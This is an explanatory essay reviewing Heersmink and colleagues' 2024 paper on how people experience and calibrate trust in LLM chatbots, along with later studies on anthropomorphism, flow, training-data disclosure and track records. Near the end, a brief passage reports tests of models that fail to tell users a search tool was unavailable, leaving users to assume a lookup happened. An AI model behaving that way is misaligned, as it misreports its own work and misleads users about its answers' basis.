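# Heersmink and coauthors on how people experience large language models and when to trust them

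## The 2024 paper and the problem of matching trust to trustworthiness

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Companies build chatbots on these models. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google launched Bard, which it later renamed Gemini, on 21 March 2023. People ask chatbots for facts, summaries and advice, and believe at least some of the answers. Most answers are accurate, but some are hallucinations, which are false or invented outputs written as fluently as the rest. Users therefore have to decide how far to believe a chatbot, usually without seeing how it produced its answer.

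*A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* (2024) treats that decision as a philosophical problem. Richard Heersmink, Barend de Rooij, María Jimena Clavel Vázquez and Matteo Colombo wrote the paper, and all four were in the philosophy department of Tilburg University in the Netherlands. *Ethics and Information Technology* accepted it on 16 May 2024 and put it online on 18 June, as article 41 of volume 26. Heersmink and his coauthors ask how to conceptualise and evaluate the epistemic relation between LLMs and their users, which means the part LLMs play in what people come to believe. They argue that chatbots are easy to use and understand while their workings stay hidden, and that both facts make it hard for users to trust them only as much as they deserve.

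### What kind of thing a chatbot is

During training, an LLM predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a sequence of text. The training procedure compares each prediction with the real continuation, adjusts the model's weights to reduce the difference, and repeats this until the predictions are good enough. The trained model then answers a user's question by continuing the text in the same way. Getting the facts right often helps with prediction, but this kind of training rewards likely continuations, which can be false.

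Heersmink and coauthors call LLMs "multifunctional computational cognitive artifacts". The cognitive scientist Donald Norman introduced the term "cognitive artifact" in a 1991 chapter, and Heersmink later adopted it. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Artifacts*, Heersmink (2013) defined cognitive artifacts as human-made objects that contribute to performing a cognitive task, such as remembering, calculating or finding information. Function alone determines what belongs in the category, so it includes chatbots, regardless of how they work internally, along with online calendars, navigation systems and search engines.

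According to Heersmink and colleagues, two features set LLMs apart from older members of the category. First, an LLM does most of the computational work. A word processor helps people type, move and correct text they compose themselves, and perhaps suggests a word, while ChatGPT generates a whole essay from a typed request. Second, an LLM is a single application that can translate, summarise, write code, answer questions and more, whereas phones and PCs do many things largely because they run many different applications.

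Heersmink and coauthors describe taking a short input and doing all the computing as completely new for a cognitive artifact, which seems too strong, since a pocket calculator does the same. But a calculator handles a much narrower range of tasks, and this matters a great deal for trust. A person can learn once how reliable a calculator is, whereas a chatbot may be excellent at translation and poor at references, and its text box looks the same for both.

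The classification also establishes that a chatbot is an instrument, and that believing its output is more like reading a thermometer than taking a person's word. The rest of the argument relies on this. Heersmink and coauthors adopt the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod's term "computational beliefs" for beliefs that people form from the output of a machine-learning system. They add that chatbots are unusual instruments because they return an answer that the user can question, follow up or challenge, whereas a search engine returns a ranked list of pages.

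### Transparency, trust and trustworthiness

Heersmink and coauthors distinguish three kinds of transparency. Reflective transparency is being able to see how a system works. It has two parts: knowing what the developers trained the system on (data transparency) and understanding why it gave a particular output (algorithmic transparency). A familiar tool has phenomenological transparency when its user attends to the task and stops noticing the tool, as Martin Heidegger's carpenter does with a hammer. Informational transparency is how easily a user can interpret and understand the information a system gives. The free chatbots of 2023 had very little reflective transparency but plenty of the other two kinds, which together help to produce what the paper calls interactional flow, a smooth and absorbed exchange.

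Heersmink and coauthors treat trust as an attitude of the user and trustworthiness as a property of the system. Drawing on Katherine Hawley's work, in which trusting someone typically involves expecting them to be competent at the task, they take trusting an LLM to mean being willing to accept its output as providing knowledge or information. Trustworthiness has two parts. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp hold that trustworthy AI meets the norms of its proper functioning, so a trustworthy LLM has to be competent at its epistemic tasks. Karen Jones adds that the trustworthy also signal what others can and cannot rely on them for.

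Signalling which answers are doubtful lets users trust a chatbot selectively, even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 95 are right. A user who accepts them all ends up with five false beliefs. Now suppose the same chatbot marks ten of those answers as doubtful, including four of the five errors. A user who accepts only the other 90 ends up with one false belief.

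Competence is hard to pin down because it depends on what a chatbot is for. If its function is to produce plausible conversation, a fluent hallucination is not a malfunction. Heersmink and colleagues choose to judge LLMs as sources of reliable information, though they grant that conversational flow is also part of a chatbot's proper functioning. Their choice is reasonable for someone asking factual questions.

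The paper's governing norm is that users should ideally match their trust in a system to its trustworthiness, which is called trust calibration. They can trust too much or too little, though Heersmink and coauthors worry almost entirely about too much trust.

### The argument in steps

The paper mixes claims about the world with claims about concepts and norms. Laid out in order, with each kind marked, the argument runs like this:

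1. Chatbots are cognitive artifacts (philosophical), and people form computational beliefs on their output (empirical).
2. Users should match their trust in a chatbot to its trustworthiness (philosophical).
3. A trustworthy chatbot is competent at its epistemic tasks and signals what it can and cannot do (philosophical).
4. Companies do not disclose exactly what they trained their models on, and even experts cannot fully explain why a model gave a particular answer (empirical).
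5. People who cannot see into a source can still judge it indirectly, for instance by its track record and biases (philosophical, after Alvin Goldman), but hidden data and workings make those checks hard to apply to chatbots (empirical).
6. Chatbots are easy to use and their answers are easy to understand, which helps to produce flow, and users can experience them as what Don Ihde called a quasi-other, something like another being (empirical, though the authors argue for it largely from philosophical accounts of experience).
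7. Flow and human-likeness lead some users to trust the answers, right or wrong (empirical).
8. Chatbots sometimes hallucinate, and a user who does not know the subject cannot tell this from the answer alone (empirical).
9. So some users will trust chatbots more than they deserve (conclusion from 2, 5, 7 and 8).
10. Hidden data and workings also make chatbots less trustworthy, because users cannot make out what the systems are competent at (conclusion from 3 and 4).
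11. So developers share the burden of calibration with users, and should redesign chatbots to make it easier (philosophical).

The two conclusions about trust are not equally secure. The first, that opacity lowers trustworthiness, follows almost directly from Jones's condition, but a critic who thinks trustworthiness is just reliability could accept every fact on the list and still reject this conclusion. The second, that some users overtrust chatbots, is a psychological claim that depends heavily on the idea that flow and human-likeness raise trust independently of accuracy.

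### The evidence behind it

Heersmink and colleagues drew on published literature and on the first author's exchanges in 2023 with Bard and the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. They did not run a user study. He asked the chatbots what data they had been trained on, who the first woman to win a Nobel Prize was, and which planet is the hottest. He also asked for a summary of Andy Clark's book *Natural-Born Cyborgs* and a short essay with references on the extended mind, two subjects he knew well enough to check the answers. Both chatbots supplied references to works that do not exist.

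A handful of prompts like these can show that a kind of error occurs, but not how often or why. In March 2023, for example, ChatGPT gave a nineteenth-century date for the *Mona Lisa* (the accepted manuscript has 1802 in one place and 1815 in another), and by July it gave 1502. Heersmink and coauthors infer that the system had learned from its mistake, perhaps through user feedback. But chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on the same day. With only one answer before and one after, we can't tell whether the system learned or the answer changed by chance.

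The exchanges also can't show what ordinary users believe. Heersmink and coauthors support the link between human-likeness and trust by citing earlier work, chiefly a 2020 overview of chatbots by Eleni Adamopoulou and Lefteris Moussiades, which predates ChatGPT. The link between flow and trust is mostly their own suggestion. It is plausible, but the paper doesn't establish whether it is true.

Heersmink and coauthors are fairly careful not to overclaim. They say that LLMs are generally accurate, that *some* users overtrust them, and that users differ widely in their knowledge and attitudes. Some users may not anthropomorphise chatbots at all. They also grant that people trust chatbots partly because most of the answers are correct, but they give this point too little weight. Someone who trusts a chatbot because its past answers have mostly checked out is following the norm of calibration.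 Some trust in chatbots is therefore deserved, and the paper offers no way to measure how much.

The products have changed as well. Heersmink and coauthors set aside the paid version of ChatGPT, which already ran on the stronger GPT-4, and describe a ChatGPT that could not search the Web. Smart, Clowes and Clark observed in *ChatGPT, extended* (2025) that it by then searched the Web without explicit instructions. The details about GPT-3.5 are out of date, but the norm and the question of how flow affects trust are still relevant.

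### Tool, or part of the mind?

Calling a chatbot an artifact doesn't settle how closely it can be integrated into its user's thinking. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a tool can literally be part of a mind. Their example was Otto, whose memory is failing and who keeps addresses in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the street in the notebook, which does for him what memory does for other people. If chatbots can play that role, the word "instrument" might suggest too much separation between them and their users.

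Smart and colleagues asked whether an LLM can itself have an extended mind. They built Digital Andy, a GPT-3.5 model with an external store of 58 of Clark's publications, nearly 980,000 words in total. When a user types a question, an app converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and adds them to the prompt along with the question. This worked. When asked who Otto is, the plain model with its default instructions described the Germanic origins of the name, while Digital Andy correctly identified the man with the notebook.

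Their verdict was still no. Otto reaches for his notebook himself, whereas Digital Andy only receives the passages that the app fetches for it. The three authors call this the agency problem but disagreed about how much it matters, and they note that newer LLMs that start their own searches may not have this problem.

They did not ask whether a chatbot can extend its user's mind. By their test, though, that case looks better than Digital Andy's, since the user starts the exchange and the answer feeds back into what they think and do. Clark takes a broad view in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems from biological and other resources.

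This is awkward for the 2024 paper. Otto acts on what his notebook says without checking it, and Heersmink had years earlier counted trust and transparency among the things that bind a person and an artifact into one cognitive system. The qualities that would make a chatbot part of someone's mind are therefore the ones that he and his colleagues warn about. For calibration, then, it matters fairly little whether the chatbot counts as part of the mind, since a wrong date for the *Mona Lisa* is wrong either way.

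Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026), in *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems*, reach a similar conclusion. They read *AI Extenders* (2019), by José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, as assuming that AI extends cognition only when it is not autonomous, and that extension always improves the user's abilities. They reject both assumptions, arguing that an autonomous system can extend someone's thinking and that the extension can leave the person no better off. They also use the philosopher Marco Fasoli's scheme, which classifies relationships between people and artifacts as constitutive (the tool is part of the cognitive process), complementary (it supports the person's own process) or substitutive (it replaces that process).

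The scheme improves on the word-processor comparison. Ordering a finished essay from ChatGPT looks substitutive, and this is the case in which, according to the 2024 paper, the work has shifted to the artifact. Asking for objections to a draft one has already written looks complementary. The program is the same in both cases, but the person with a draft has something to check the answer against. How well someone can calibrate their trust probably depends on which of these they are doing, and a single label for LLMs hides that. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) would redraw the categories. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, they coin "midtended" for thinking with generative AI, which they place between intended and extended cognition.

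### From cognitive artifacts to deskilling

Heersmink, the paper's first author, has written since the early 2010s about how artifacts change memory, thinking and identity. His 2013 taxonomy classified cognitive artifacts, a 2015 article supplied the definition of informational transparency, and a 2018 article examined which intellectual virtues people need when they use search engines. More recently, he has worried about what happens to users' own abilities. In *Use of large language models might affect our cognitive skills* (2024), a short comment in *Nature Human Behaviour*, he warned that generating sophisticated text with little input could impoverish people's writing and thinking. In 2026 he returned to the subject in *Large language models and cognitive deskilling*, an online seminar for the University of Exeter on 5 March, and *The ethics of large language models and cognitive deskilling*,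 a talk at a symposium in Tilburg on 3 July. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), who study the effects of handing cognitive work to AI, recommend separating skills from basic cognitive abilities. Heersmink's worry needs that distinction, because evidence that people write worse without practice would not show that they had become less intelligent. Losing skills alone could still make users' trust less well calibrated, since someone who can no longer summarise a text unaided is poorly placed to notice a bad summary.

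## Noticing what makes a chatbot's answers feel trustworthy

Heersmink and colleagues offer two explanations for why an answer can feel trustworthy before anyone has checked it. Users may respond to a chatbot as if it were a person, and they may become so absorbed in a smooth exchange that they never think to check what it says.

### The chatbot as a quasi-other

Ihde's quasi-other is more than an object but less of an other than an animal or a person. In *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), he called relating to an artifact as a quasi-other an "alterity relation". According to Heersmink and colleagues, people in this relation anthropomorphise the artifact, projecting onto it human-like properties such as emotions, intentions, memory or even consciousness.

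Several features of the 2023 chatbots encouraged this. ChatGPT's answers appeared word by word, almost as if someone were typing. Bard paused for a few seconds before showing a whole answer, and the pause could look like thinking. Both chatbots wrote "I", kept track of the conversation, answered follow-up questions and could usually handle badly worded questions. Heersmink and colleagues expected a face and a voice to strengthen the effect.

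Their most striking example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who worked on LaMDA, the model that Bard first ran on. After talking with it about religion, emotions and fears, Lemoine said that it was conscious and had a mind equivalent to a human child's. Heersmink and colleagues reject his conclusion, but they think the case shows how well chatbots imitate human language. It also suggests that even people with technical knowledge can come to believe a chatbot is conscious. But Lemoine is only one person, and believing that a chatbot has feelings is very different from trusting it for facts such as dates.

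Estimates of how common the impression is depend a lot on how researchers ask. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious. But when asked to explain in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Far more mentioned the flow of the conversation (32.1%), how well the chatbot understood their perspective (24.4%) and how fast it responded (22.5%). So the two explanations overlap, because a smooth exchange is one of the things that make a chatbot seem human.

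The "quasi" matters too. The review *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025) reports that people can behave towards artificial agents much as they do towards humans, while showing the agents less moral concern.

### The tool that drops out of attention

The other explanation starts from phenomenological transparency, as in Heidegger's example of the carpenter who stops noticing the hammer. Maurice Merleau-Ponty made a similar point about a blind person who senses the surroundings through a cane. This transparency usually takes practice, and beginners notice their tools a great deal.

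Heidegger distinguished three ways of encountering an object, which Heersmink and colleagues illustrate with a computer mouse. While the mouse works, it is ready-to-hand, meaning its user watches the cursor and forgets the mouse. When the battery runs out, the mouse becomes unready-to-hand, and the user has to attend to it until it works again. In a museum exhibition on the history of computing, the same mouse would be present-at-hand, an object for visitors to examine.

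Donald Norman turned readiness-to-hand into a goal for designers. In *The Invisible Computer* (1998) he wrote that a tool should fit its task so well that it feels like "a natural extension of the person". Chatbots come close to this because users just type into a box and read the answer underneath, and after a few sessions no longer have to look for the buttons.

Unlike a hammer, a chatbot produces text that its user has to understand, so its answers also need informational transparency. This transparency comes in degrees and depends on the reader. Anyone with basic English can understand the sentence "Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize" at a glance, but someone who has just started learning the language can't. Users who find an answer difficult can ask the chatbot for a simpler one.

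When users stop noticing the interface and find the answers easy to read, one question leads to the next. Heersmink and colleagues say people can lose track of time in this interactional flow.

Users can't judge an answer's accuracy by how easy it is to read. A sentence that dates the *Mona Lisa* to 1815 is as easy to read as one that dates it to 1503. Yet ease of reading affects what people believe. *Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) reviews experiments in which people judged statements to be truer when they were printed in an easy-to-read font, and rated rhyming aphorisms as more accurate than non-rhyming ones with the same meaning. These experiments support a link between informational transparency and trust better than the 2024 paper's own examples do, and the link doesn't require readers to imagine a person behind the text.

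### When an error breaks the flow

Flow can stop when the user notices something wrong. The chatbot then becomes unready-to-hand, like the mouse with the flat battery. The user pauses, wonders why it gave that answer, and may start to doubt the earlier ones.

Heersmink and colleagues use ChatGPT's nineteenth-century date for the *Mona Lisa* as their example. The date in their main text, 1815, is almost 300 years after Leonardo died in 1519. Google Search gave the date as 1503.

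Unlike a flat battery, which interrupts every user, a chatbot's wrong date of 1815 interrupts only users who know roughly when Leonardo lived, and they needed the chatbot least. An error that users don't recognise doesn't interrupt them, so it doesn't make the chatbot seem less trustworthy to them.

Users miss some of a chatbot's errors, which distorts their record of how reliable it is. Leaving aside correct answers that they wrongly reject, the error rate they experience is the true error rate multiplied by the share of errors they recognise. If a chatbot gets 10% of art-history questions wrong and a user spots one error in five, it will seem to that user to be wrong 2% of the time. Trust based on this record will be too high, even if the user keeps it carefully.

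### Can a chatbot be both?

Heersmink and colleagues describe chatbots both as quasi-others, which people attend to, and as ready-to-hand tools, which people have stopped attending to. They do not discuss the tension between these two explanations.

The best way to reconcile them is to say that users stop noticing the interface while the apparent speaker stands out. Similarly, telephone callers forget the handset but not the person at the other end. The wording of the 2024 paper allows this reading, since its examples of what users stop noticing are text bars, icons and scroll bars. People also seem able to experience a machine in both ways at once. In a meta-analysis of how customers respond to automated agents, Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) describe these agents as hybrid beings that can feel both humanlike and machine-like.

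This removes the contradiction, but it weakens the explanation of trust. Telephones are about as transparent as tools can be, and people still disbelieve callers who ask for their bank details. An interface that recedes from attention doesn't by itself give users any particular reason to believe the answer. Heersmink and colleagues need the stronger claim that users don't scrutinize the answers themselves, for which they later draw on the philosopher Michael Wheeler.

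The reconciliation also does not settle when people notice the speaker. Someone asking for the painting's date is probably thinking about the painting and may not be thinking about the chatbot at all, while someone asking for advice about a marriage might be. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. In one half of the experiment, people who discussed relationships or lifestyle with a chatbot rated it as more human-like than people who discussed biology or history (4.09 against 3.32 on a seven-point scale). Trust did not differ significantly between the topics.

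### Does seeming human raise trust?

Heersmink and colleagues write that the more people anthropomorphise LLMs, the more they tend to trust the responses. But anthropomorphising can mean crediting a chatbot with intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, or with experience, such as happiness and fear. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, examined whether these two kinds of attribution relate differently to taking a chatbot's advice. They asked 410 US adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw advice labelled as ChatGPT's and could change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants, so the researchers could control its accuracy. Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness and 20 other mental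 states from 1 to 100.

People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often (B = 0.31, p < 0.001), and people who credited it with more experience took it less often (B = −1.04, p = 0.042). The coefficient for experience is larger but less certain, and the average experience rating was only 12. Belief in ChatGPT's consciousness correlated slightly negatively with advice-taking (r = −0.10) but positively with self-reported general trust in ChatGPT (r = 0.25). Someone with Lemoine's beliefs might therefore say they trust ChatGPT more without following more of its advice. Colombatto and colleagues measured these beliefs but did not manipulate them, so their study can't show that the beliefs caused the behaviour.

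Their data also illustrate what happens when users can't recognise errors. The advice was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers. Participants still switched in 58.3% of the cases where it contradicted them, and ended up no more accurate. They also didn't grow warier, and switched slightly more often in the last 20 questions than in the first 20. The experiment was short and wasn't designed to study learning, but this is what one would expect if unnoticed errors don't reduce trust.

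Kadambi and colleagues prompted Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, and 58 people, mostly young adults, rated it over 18 exchanges each. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.72, where d is the difference in standard deviations). The same step in warmth raised it by 0.6 points. Warmth also made the chatbot seem more human (1.3 points, d = 0.40), while competence had no significant effect on how human it seemed. Another 57 people rated versions that differed in empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot seemed to grasp the user's state of mind, but seeming to share the user's feelings had no significant effect.

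Participants trusted the chatbot more when it appeared more competent. This is reassuring, because calibrated trust should follow competence. But a chatbot can also appear competent when it gives a well-formatted reference to a book that doesn't exist.

The largest of these experiments found no average effect of human-likeness on trust. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave 2,400 people in six countries different versions of GPT-4o. The most humanlike version had a personal name, varied its response speed, used emojis and asked friendly follow-up questions. People rated it 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than the least humanlike version and sent it more messages (d = 0.25). They then played a trust game, in which a player hands over points in the hope of getting more back, and entrusted practically the same amount to both versions (d = 0.002). The researchers could rule out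 an average effect as large as d = 0.20.

This result also counts against the flow explanation, because the extra messages suggest that people were more absorbed but no more trusting. It doesn't refute either explanation, though, because the conversations were about everyday subjects and giving points to a chatbot is different from accepting its answers, which is what Heersmink and colleagues mean by trust. Trust also varied by country, with Brazilians reporting more in humanlike versions and Japanese participants reporting less in one of them. These differences are tentative because each version was tested with about 100 people per country.

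Jaidka and Cai describe an experiment that comes closer to testing the conversational format. Participants in the United States and India explored political information through a chatbot or a static list of results. The chatbot users reported greater confidence and larger gains in knowledge. But those whose chatbot used a GPT-4o search system became less accurate at spotting misinformation.

The word "I" seems to matter less than Heersmink and coauthors suppose. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 US adults received the same prepared answers, introduced by either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". The pronoun did not change how human the system seemed. A synthetic voice made the system seem more human and its answers seem more accurate, but neither cue changed ratings of its overall trustworthiness. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues varied the same two cues in *Generational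 differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (2026), and also found a consistent effect of voice but no general effect of "I". Gen Z adults in particular anthropomorphised and trusted the system less.

Many chatbots now fill the pause before an answer with a few lines of "thinking". In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them. One group received only a suggestion. The others first saw, for five seconds, a statement that stressed either emotional support or expertise. The expertise statement raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100, and the emotional one raised warmth from 4.0 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. Neither had a significant effect on perceived competence. One participant said the pause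 made the conversation feel "more real and human", while another was irritated by the wait.

The researchers generated these statements separately from the suggestions, and used the same prompt for the suggestions in every group, including the people who read that the chatbot would rely on "evidence-based strategies". The score rose although nothing in the advice justified it, which is the kind of effect Heersmink and colleagues worry about. But no group waited five seconds without a statement, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the text from that of the pause. Three of the four questions behind the score were about understanding, and only one was about trust.

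Stefanie Klein's 2025 meta-analysis found that human-like cues in text-based agents slightly increase social responses, including trust, and that the effect varies with the cue and the task (summarised in Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026, *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*). The 2024 paper's claim is therefore roughly right on average, but weak. For factual questions, how clever a chatbot seems probably affects trust more than how human it seems.

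### Using chatbots without trusting them

Most users may not trust chatbots in the first place. Jaidka and Cai cite a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which two thirds said they used AI regularly but fewer than half were willing to trust it. In a study of more than 81,000 people in 159 countries, unreliability was the most common concern about AI, although respondents valued AI's help with decisions. Jaidka and Cai conclude that heavy use of AI reflects its convenience more than users' confidence in it.

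The totals from the 47 countries imply only that at least a sixth of respondents (two thirds minus a half) used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. That is the share if everyone who was willing to trust AI also used it regularly, and the real share could be much larger. People may also distrust AI in general, perhaps because they worry about privacy or jobs, and still believe what a chatbot has just told them about Marie Curie.

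Whether reliance shows trust depends partly on how the terms are defined. In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue that convenience is one cause of trust, because people trust chatbots that save them effort on the grounds that the chatbots "work". Jaidka and Cai define trust as a willingness to accept and act on an output without checking it, and treat reliance as behaviour that may or may not express that willingness. Their distinction seems more useful, since a student with a deadline may hand in an answer she only half believes.

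The population quiz gives a rough idea of how closely people's reliance on a chatbot matches the trust they report. Colombatto and colleagues found that advice-taking correlated at 0.58 with people's stated trust in ChatGPT on that task, and at 0.41 with their stated trust in its advice generally. The second correlation means that general trust accounts for only about 17% of the variation in advice-taking. Reliance is therefore decent evidence that someone trusts a chatbot with the task at hand, and weaker evidence that they trust it in general.

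So the surveys count against the idea that users come to believe whatever a fluent quasi-other tells them, but they don't show that users are careful. Jaidka and Cai also report a study that tracked the browsing of 900 US adults. People who saw an AI-generated summary clicked on one of its cited sources in only 1% of visits. Some of them probably didn't care enough about the question to check. For those who did care, a general belief that AI is unreliable would not have helped much, because it applies equally to right and wrong answers. To judge how much to trust an answer, they would need evidence about the particular system and the kind of question they were asking.

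## Checking whether a chatbot deserves trust when its workings are hidden

One way to get that evidence is to ask the chatbot where its answers come from. Heersmink and his colleagues report that he tried this with ChatGPT and Bard in July and August 2023. He first asked both chatbots what data their developers had trained them on. Neither OpenAI nor Google had published a full account, and the chatbots' replies did not provide one. ChatGPT's training data was known to include Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, but outsiders could not tell exactly what else OpenAI had used or how it had chosen the data.

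He then asked about particular answers. Both chatbots correctly named Marie Curie as the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. Bard linked to Wikipedia's list of female Nobel laureates, while ChatGPT gave no source. Both wrote decent summaries of Clark's *Natural-Born Cyborgs*. ChatGPT's reply about its sources didn't make clear whether the summary drew only on the book. Bard mentioned online articles and essays about the book, but when Heersmink asked which ones, it answered, "As a language model, I'm not able to assist you with that."

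The chatbots did worse on the essay about the extended mind. ChatGPT cited a 2018 article by "B. Hutchinson" in *Philosophical Psychology*, and Bard cited a 2012 MIT Press book by J. Sutton and P. Levy. Neither work exists. John Sutton and Neil Levy are real philosophers who have written about the extended mind, but never together. "Hutchinson" may be a garbled version of Edwin Hutchins, who helped found the related theory of distributed cognition. An expert would notice this fairly quickly, but a novice might think the essay was based on real literature because it had references. A novice can search for the titles, though, so invented references are easier to catch than most hallucinations.

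A chatbot's statements about its sources deserve the same suspicion. The chatbot generates them the same way it generates any other text, so Bard may never have drawn on the essays it mentioned. Heersmink and colleagues take Bard's reply as proof that the summary used other material, but the reply is not reliable evidence of that. Their better evidence for data opacity is that the companies had not published information about the data.

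Publishing it would not remove algorithmic opacity. Anyone can learn how LLMs work in general from videos and popular articles. But a trained model computes each token from an enormous number of weights, and training adjusts these together without giving each fact its own weight. Someone who understands this can explain why chatbots sometimes get dates wrong, but not why ChatGPT dated the *Mona Lisa* to 1815 rather than, say, 1715.

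### What companies now disclose

Heersmink and colleagues cited the 2023 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40.69 in 2025. The researchers revised the indicators for 2025, so the small gain since 2023 doesn't show that companies have become more open. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The middle group, which includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, averaged 36. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

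The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that the leading developers had still not published any summaries.

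Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) described the summaries as hard to find and mostly vague. No developer had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the official template calls for them. The Irish research group's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, and 46 models apparently lack one.

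OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a company can disclose. It puts the text data at more than 10 trillion tokens and dates the crawled material from about March 2013 to May 2026. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, which Heersmink and colleagues already knew about in 2023. It describes the most relevant crawled websites only by type, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories". The AI Accountability Lab gave the summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, using a method its researchers set out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Some summaries from the developer Pleias received an A+ for both, so more detail is possible.

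Better summaries would mainly help copyright holders, who want to know whether a developer has used their work. Someone with a question about medieval Lithuanian law needs to know how well the model learned the subject, which they couldn't determine even from a complete list of websites. The summary for GPT-6 Astra does mention "strong English coverage", which might make a user more careful about topics covered mostly in other languages.

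### Goldman's checks on experts

People also have to judge human experts whose work they can't follow. Alvin Goldman called this the novice-expert problem. It is hardest when two experts disagree, because the novice understands neither their data nor their methods. Goldman suggested five indirect checks:

- how good the expert's arguments are, including how well the expert presents them
- how well the arguments fit the consensus among experts
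- how other experts rate this expert
- the expert's track record
- the expert's interests and biases

Someone who can't read a climate model can use these checks to work out that an expert who denies catastrophic climate change is probably wrong.

Heersmink and colleagues think similar checks could work for chatbots. They compare chatbots to what Thomas Simpson called surrogate experts, tools that can't testify but can direct users to what real experts have said. They argue that opacity weakens three of the checks (track record, bias and appraisal by experts).

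### Track record

By 2023 ChatGPT had passed legal and medical exams, and GPT-4 had outperformed most human test takers. Heersmink and colleagues call this record impressive but cite critics who think LLMs are probably reliable only on subjects that their training data covers well. If so, users need to know which subjects those are, but data opacity prevents them from finding out.

As an invented example, suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time on common topics and 70% of the time on rare ones. A user who learned to trust it on common topics would expect 5 errors in 100 rare questions but get about 30. Knowing the chatbot's overall accuracy wouldn't help much. If 90% of questions are about common topics, it is right 92.5% of the time overall (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70), which still greatly overstates its accuracy on rare ones.

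Users may be able to avoid this mistake without seeing the training data. Researchers could test the chatbot on each topic and publish the results, just as people can check a thermometer against a better one without knowing how either works. But hidden training data can make these tests unreliable too. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may only show that the model memorised the answers. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. This seems a stronger reason for disclosure than the one Heersmink and colleagues give, because the problem affects even people who rely on others' tests.

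Recent models have improved but still make many errors on hard questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page that reproduces results from Anthropic's model card, describes Anthropic's test of difficult factual questions, run without web search. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, answered 60.1% correctly, against 41% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. It was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. When it gave an answer, it was therefore right about 69% of the time. That is close to the invented figure for rare topics, though Anthropic's questions were meant to be hard.

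For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These conversations were especially likely to produce errors, so OpenAI warns against reading the results as error rates in normal use. Neither company's test measures how often a current chatbot with web search gets an ordinary question wrong, which is what users would most like to know.

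Web search lets users check an answer's source, which was often impossible in 2023. It may also mislead them in a new way, if they assume that the chatbot has looked something up when it has not. OpenAI tested for this by giving models tasks that would normally need a search while the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool in its final message ten times as often as Astra did.

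Improvements like these also make old experience less useful. Someone who spent months learning where GPT-5.6 Sol goes wrong knows much less about Astra.

### Bias and interests

LLMs pick up biases from their training data, including factual mistakes, stereotypes and hostility towards particular groups. Heersmink and colleagues give the example of a model associating women with domestic roles and men with professional ones. Some of these associations may accurately reflect the data but still lead users to misleading generalisations. Users who can't see the data or how the developer filtered it will struggle to predict which biases remain.

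Users can still check a chatbot's answers for bias when its workings are hidden. For example, a user can ask for career advice twice, changing only the name from John to Joan, and compare the answers. One comparison proves little because a chatbot's answers vary anyway, but researchers can repeat the test thousands of times. Opacity makes it harder to know which biases to look for, but it interferes much less with measuring a bias that someone already suspects.

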